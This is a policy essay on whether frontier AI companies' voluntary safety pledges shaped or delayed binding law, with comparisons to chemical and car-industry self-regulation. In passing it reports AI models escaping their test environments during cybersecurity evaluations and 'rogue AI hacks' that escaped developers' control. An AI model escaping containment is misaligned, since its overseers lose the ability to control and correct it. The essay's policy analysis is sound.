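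Some flexibility in a promise is also sensible. Anthropic suspended some of its cybersecurity evaluations after its models escaped from their test environments. A company that had promised to run a particular test before every release would have had to choose between breaking its promise and repeating a test it no longer thought was safe. It could avoid that choice by promising to either run the test or publish its reasons for skipping it, and the FTC could still check whether it had done one or the other.

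## Did the promises lead to binding law or delay it?

In the United States, the companies' promises supplied much of the content of later laws, but nobody can show whether they sped up or delayed those laws. California and New York have passed laws requiring the kind of safety frameworks that companies had published voluntarily. Congress has passed no comparable law. When it came under pressure to act in September 2026, the speaker of the House praised the industry's newest promises instead of proposing a bill.

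### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that voluntary pledges serve as early drafts of law. Companies try out a practice, lawmakers see what it involves, and they then make it compulsory. If this is right, later laws should resemble the pledges, and lawmakers should refer to what companies already do. Signatories should also object to these laws less than other firms do, because they already bear most of the cost of complying.

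The delay hypothesis is that pledges reduce the pressure on lawmakers to pass binding rules. In the regulatory-threat model, companies sign because they hope this will make a law less likely. If the hypothesis is right, bills should stall after companies sign, and opponents of those bills should cite the pledges as a reason to wait.

The same pledge could delay a law and later contribute to it, for example by holding it off for five years and then supplying its wording. A pledge may also have made no difference because something else held lawmakers up. A pledge's effect on a law's content is much easier to check than its effect on timing. Anyone can compare the two texts, but measuring a delay requires estimating when the law would have passed without the pledge.

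### Executive Order 14110

The first binding federal duty on frontier developers came three months after the first White House commitments. Biden's order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act to collect information from companies that were developing very large models or intended to. The companies had to report their training plans and how they secured the training, who held the model weights and how the companies protected them, and the results of their red-teaming.

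The order's list of tests shows its connection to the pledges most clearly. According to the White House text, until the government issued its own guidance on red-teaming, companies were to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on using tools to influence real or virtual events, and on self-replication. These match four of the five dangers in the 2023 commitments, leaving out only bias and discrimination.

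The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Llama 3.1 used about 3.8 × 10²⁵, so it was at 38% of the general threshold. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them if they could perform 10²⁰ operations per second. Running at its theoretical maximum, such a cluster would take

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds,

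or just under 12 days, to train a model that reached the threshold.

The order required companies to report test results but not to run tests. A company that had not tested for biological weapons had no results to send, at least until the guidance came out. Only the voluntary commitments called for such tests. The reporting threshold was also so high that probably no model released while the order was in force exceeded it, although companies planning models above the threshold still had to report.

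The Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finished it. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order is good evidence for the draft hypothesis, since the government made part of a pledge compulsory within months, as officials had said they would. But because Congress had not passed it into law, Trump could revoke it on his own.

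### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature first tried to go well beyond the pledges. In August 2024 it passed Democratic state senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047, which covered models that cost at least $100 million and took 10²⁶ operations to train (Engadget, *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*). Developers would have had to test these models for safety, keep the ability to shut them down and undergo annual outside audits (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). They would also have faced a form of liability. Many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, opposed the bill (Gluck 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*).

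Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The delay hypothesis predicts that he would have cited the companies' promises as a reason to wait, but he did not include them among his stated reasons.

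Newsom then convened a group of experts, and Wiener based a narrower bill, SB 53, on their advice. The Carnegie Endowment observed in 2025 that several states had moved from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly one year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) acknowledges in its opening findings that major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice" voluntarily. It adds that reporting had to become mandatory because not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail. The draft hypothesis predicts that lawmakers would write almost exactly this. The table compares the bill's main duties with the promises they resemble.

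| Voluntary promise | Duty in SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul, 2024) | Write, publish and comply with one |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk (Seoul) | Describe how the company sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities |
| Publish reasons for changing approach (Seoul) | Publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days |
| Explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" (Seoul) | Summarise how far outside evaluators took part in assessing each new model |
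| Report publicly on significant new models, with no deadline (White House, 2023) | Publish a report before or at the same time as release |
| Protect unreleased model weights (White House) | Describe the security practices that protect them |
| Hold back a model whose risk is too high (Seoul) | None, unless the company's own framework requires it |

The full set of duties applies to developers with annual revenues above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Smaller developers of such models publish a simpler report.

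A company still chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, but the law requires it to "comply with" the framework it publishes, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. The law also forbids materially false statements about whether a company is following its framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A broken promise can therefore be illegal even if it misled no customer, whereas the Federal Trade Commission would have to show that customers were likely to be misled.

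Google took 22 days to publish a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a delay that would now probably be illegal if the model was above the computing threshold. The law exempts giving a model to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate it, so Google might still call the release experimental, but that would be hard to argue for a release to hundreds of millions of people.

SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. The law requires a company to keep a promise only while it remains in the company's framework, and the company may weaken that framework if it explains the change within 30 days.

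Lawmakers also weakened the bill considerably before passing it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), they dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million to meet opponents' concerns. For the smallest company subject to the full set of duties, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, while the EU's maximum is 3%. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

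The committee reports that another cut limited some kinds of "critical safety incident" to events that cause actual harm, so a model that escapes its developer's control counts only if someone dies or is injured. The cut soon mattered. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not apply to the OpenAI hack that summer, which Wiener called a mistake.

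Anthropic supported SB 53, whose requirements were largely in line with what the company already did, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Several technology trade groups opposed the bill or wanted it amended. Anthropic already had a detailed framework, so its support fits the hypothesis that voluntary pledges served as a draft for binding law. It also suggests that lawmakers who use pledges this way may end up requiring only what the leading companies were willing to do. SB 1047, which would have required audits and a shutdown switch that companies had not promised, failed.

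Even so, a law of this kind can be a useful start. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules, since governments don't yet know which safety practices work. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law includes no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law does protect whistleblowers who work on safety, which none of the voluntary texts did, but ARI's objection is serious because developers write nearly everything the public sees.

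### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's.

New York's law uses the same thresholds as SB 53 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days unless someone is in imminent danger. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the public won't see these reports because they are exempt from the state's public records law, as they are in California. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026)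 reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

New York opened a registration website for large developers on 10 November. A week later its attorney general, Letitia James, announced a dedicated unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Nobody has had to comply yet, so it is too early to know whether the unit will find more violations than California's system.

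Illinois passed a similar law in mid-2026, which applies from 2027. KPMG's *State AI safety laws* (2026) suggests that the three laws could become a national standard in practice. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* likewise sees an emerging consensus on requiring companies to implement and publish safety frameworks, and counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of it. California enacted its law on safety frameworks only 16 months after companies promised them in Seoul.

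The hacking incidents have since pushed California further. Moses reports that on 18 September 2026 Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent verification, kill switches and wider incident reporting. The first two resemble parts of the bill Newsom vetoed two years earlier. Around the start of December, the state's attorney general and a state senator introduced a bill to set "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). No company had promised anything like a speed limit, so the pledges can't have been the model for it.

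### The federal effort to override state laws

Congress can override state laws on frontier AI, and courts can strike them down. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the task force has to persuade judges that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute.

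The threat has not stopped the states, which were increasingly regulating AI six months later, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Moses wrote in November that California's laws were among the task force's targets, but SB 53 was still in force.

If Congress overrode the state laws without imposing duties of its own, American developers would be back to voluntary promises at home. But a draft Senate bill in September combined an override with federal rules that would go much further than any of the state laws they replaced. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models.

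### The Senate and the Warner bill

On 29 September 2026, the day of the White House accord, the Democratic senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill on frontier AI by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single objection blocks. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the commerce committee, objected, so the Senate never voted on the bill.

The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), frontier developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. The voluntary framework under Trump's June order allows for up to 30 days. Developers would also have had to adopt safety plans and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat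 to national security.

The best evidence for the hypothesis that the promises delayed binding law is what Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said at the White House that day. He promised that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel" but didn't commit to any legislation, and he praised the industry's "statement of principles" for its internal controls and outside reviews. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator who co-sponsored Warner's bill, doubted that companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves.

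But the accord probably did not cause the bill to fail. Two weeks earlier, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was hard to reach and that Trump still opposed regulation. Cruz was also negotiating a separate bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Hours before the White House released the accord, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that those talks were at a standstill. Some senators may have known that an agreement was coming, though, so the order of events doesn't rule out the accord as a cause.

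Cruz's stated objections had little to do with the accord either. Cruz thought the bill gave too much power to the board and the Commerce Department, and wanted a federal law to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. The accord was a convenient argument for politicians who already opposed regulation, but there is no sign that it changed anyone's vote.

Some of that day's comments better fit the hypothesis that the promises served as a draft for binding law. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, suggested starting the legislative process in part by asking the industry what "self-imposed regs" it could work with. The signatories wrote that codifying their steps might make sense over time.

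Warner plans to keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, when Cruz will lose the committee chair. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so Warner will have to reintroduce it. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto one that passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

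A law would therefore need Republican votes, and some are available. The Republican Josh Hawley supports mandatory testing before release, and Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* that senators have also proposed disclosure duties that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce. The newsletter Transformer judged after the midterms that strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

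The new Congress will be a better test of the two hypotheses than the old one. If the accord is a draft of binding law, the bills of 2027 are likely to require outside auditors and board committees like those the six companies promised. If it is a delaying tactic, opponents of the bills are likely to argue that Congress ought to wait for the results of the audits.

### Responsible Care

Older industries have a longer record of voluntary commitments. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American chemical trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes on safety and pollution that it made a condition of membership in 1989. Members assessed their own progress, and for more than a decade the programme required no outside audits.

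In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme worked. They used government data on toxic releases from about 3,600 plants, owned by some 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's releases with those expected from a plant of its size in its industry. This let them check whether members improved faster than non-members after the programme began.

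Members did not improve faster than non-members, and the evidence suggested they improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more for their size and industry were more likely to be members. A later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) covered 1988 to 2001 and found that members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted air pollution than comparable plants owned by non-members.

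Companies in these studies chose whether to belong to the association, so members may have differed from other firms in ways the researchers could not measure. The studies also relied on plants to report their own releases. If the programme spread good practices to non-members, comparing the two groups would understate its benefits. Both studies show that companies can sign a pledge without performing better, but they do not show that the pledge delayed a law, because they measured pollution rather than legislation.

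A different part of the programme provides some evidence on timing. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress considered a law to protect chemical plants from terrorists. The trade association added a security code to Responsible Care in June 2002. A Senate committee unanimously approved a bill the next month, but the industry lobbied against it and the full Senate never voted. In October 2006, Congress gave the government power to regulate security at chemical plants. This sequence fits the delay hypothesis, although the lobbying could have stopped the bill even without the code.

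Researchers could study Responsible Care only because Congress had passed a law in 1986, three years before the programme began, that required plants to publish their toxic releases. State laws on frontier AI could be useful in the same way if the reports they require are detailed enough to compare.

### The carmakers' promise

In 1998 the European carmakers' association promised that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. That was about a quarter less than the 1995 average of about 186 grams. Japanese and Korean carmakers made the same promise with a deadline of 2009. The European Commission had warned that it would consider legislation if the industry missed the target.

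New cars sold in the EU averaged about 154 grams in 2008. The industry had achieved 32 grams of the 46-gram cut it promised, or 70%. By early 2007 the Commission could see that carmakers would miss the target and announced that it would legislate. It proposed a regulation that December, and the EU adopted it in April 2009. The regulation set a limit of 130 grams for the average new car, phased in between 2012 and 2015.

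The association made the promise as a group, so no single company was responsible for missing the target. The regulation set a target for each carmaker, with fines of up to €95 per car for every gram over it. A company that sold a million cars averaging 5 grams over its target could owe up to €475 million.

Official emissions then fell faster, to about 120 grams in 2015, partly because carmakers had become better at passing the laboratory test. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that cars emitted 9% more on the road than in the test in 2001 and 42% more in 2015. Adjusted for this gap, average emissions fell from about 185 grams to 170 over those years, while the official figure fell from 170 to 120. Fuel prices, car taxes and the 2008 recession also affected which cars people bought, so the regulation was not the only cause of the faster decline.

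Both hypotheses fit this case. The law used the same measure as the promise, an average across new cars, and relied on data that governments had begun collecting to monitor the promise. But the law came almost eleven years after the promise. The promise probably caused less delay than that, because the law took 16 months to pass after the Commission proposed it. If the Commission had proposed a law in mid-1998 and it had passed equally fast, it would have taken effect as law in late 1999, more than nine years earlier. The promise could not have delayed the law by much more than that, and may not have delayed it at all if member states would have rejected a law in the 1990s.

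The carmakers' promise had a numerical target, a deadline and public data, so everyone could see it was failing and the Commission had a strong case for a law. Most AI pledges have none of these, so a legislature waiting for proof that they have failed might wait much longer.

### The missing comparison

The hypothesis that the promises served as a draft for binding law fits the state laws and Executive Order 14110 well, at least for their content. The hypothesis that promises delay binding law fits the chemical security code and perhaps Johnson's remarks. Neither explains Newsom's veto of SB 1047, since his objections were about which models to regulate.

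Researchers cannot directly test whether the AI pledges delayed a federal law, because they cannot observe the same Congress and the same companies without the pledges. Comparisons with other countries are a poor substitute. The EU had no pledges from frontier developers in 2023 and passed a law, but its bill predated the White House commitments, and its code of practice came only after the law.

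Comparing American states also doesn't show whether the White House pledges led to binding law or delayed it, because the pledges applied in every state. California passed a law and most states didn't, but California also has most of the leading developers and a legislature with a large Democratic majority.

More evidence could help clarify whether the pledges sped up or delayed binding law. Private correspondence might show whether companies offered the 2026 accord in exchange for less legislation, and senators' staff could say whether any votes depended on it. The Biden administration's records could show whether officials dropped a stronger proposal in 2023 because companies had agreed to sign. Until such records come out, the evidence supports only the conclusion that the pledges shaped what the laws contain. Whether they affected when the laws passed, and by how much, is unknown.
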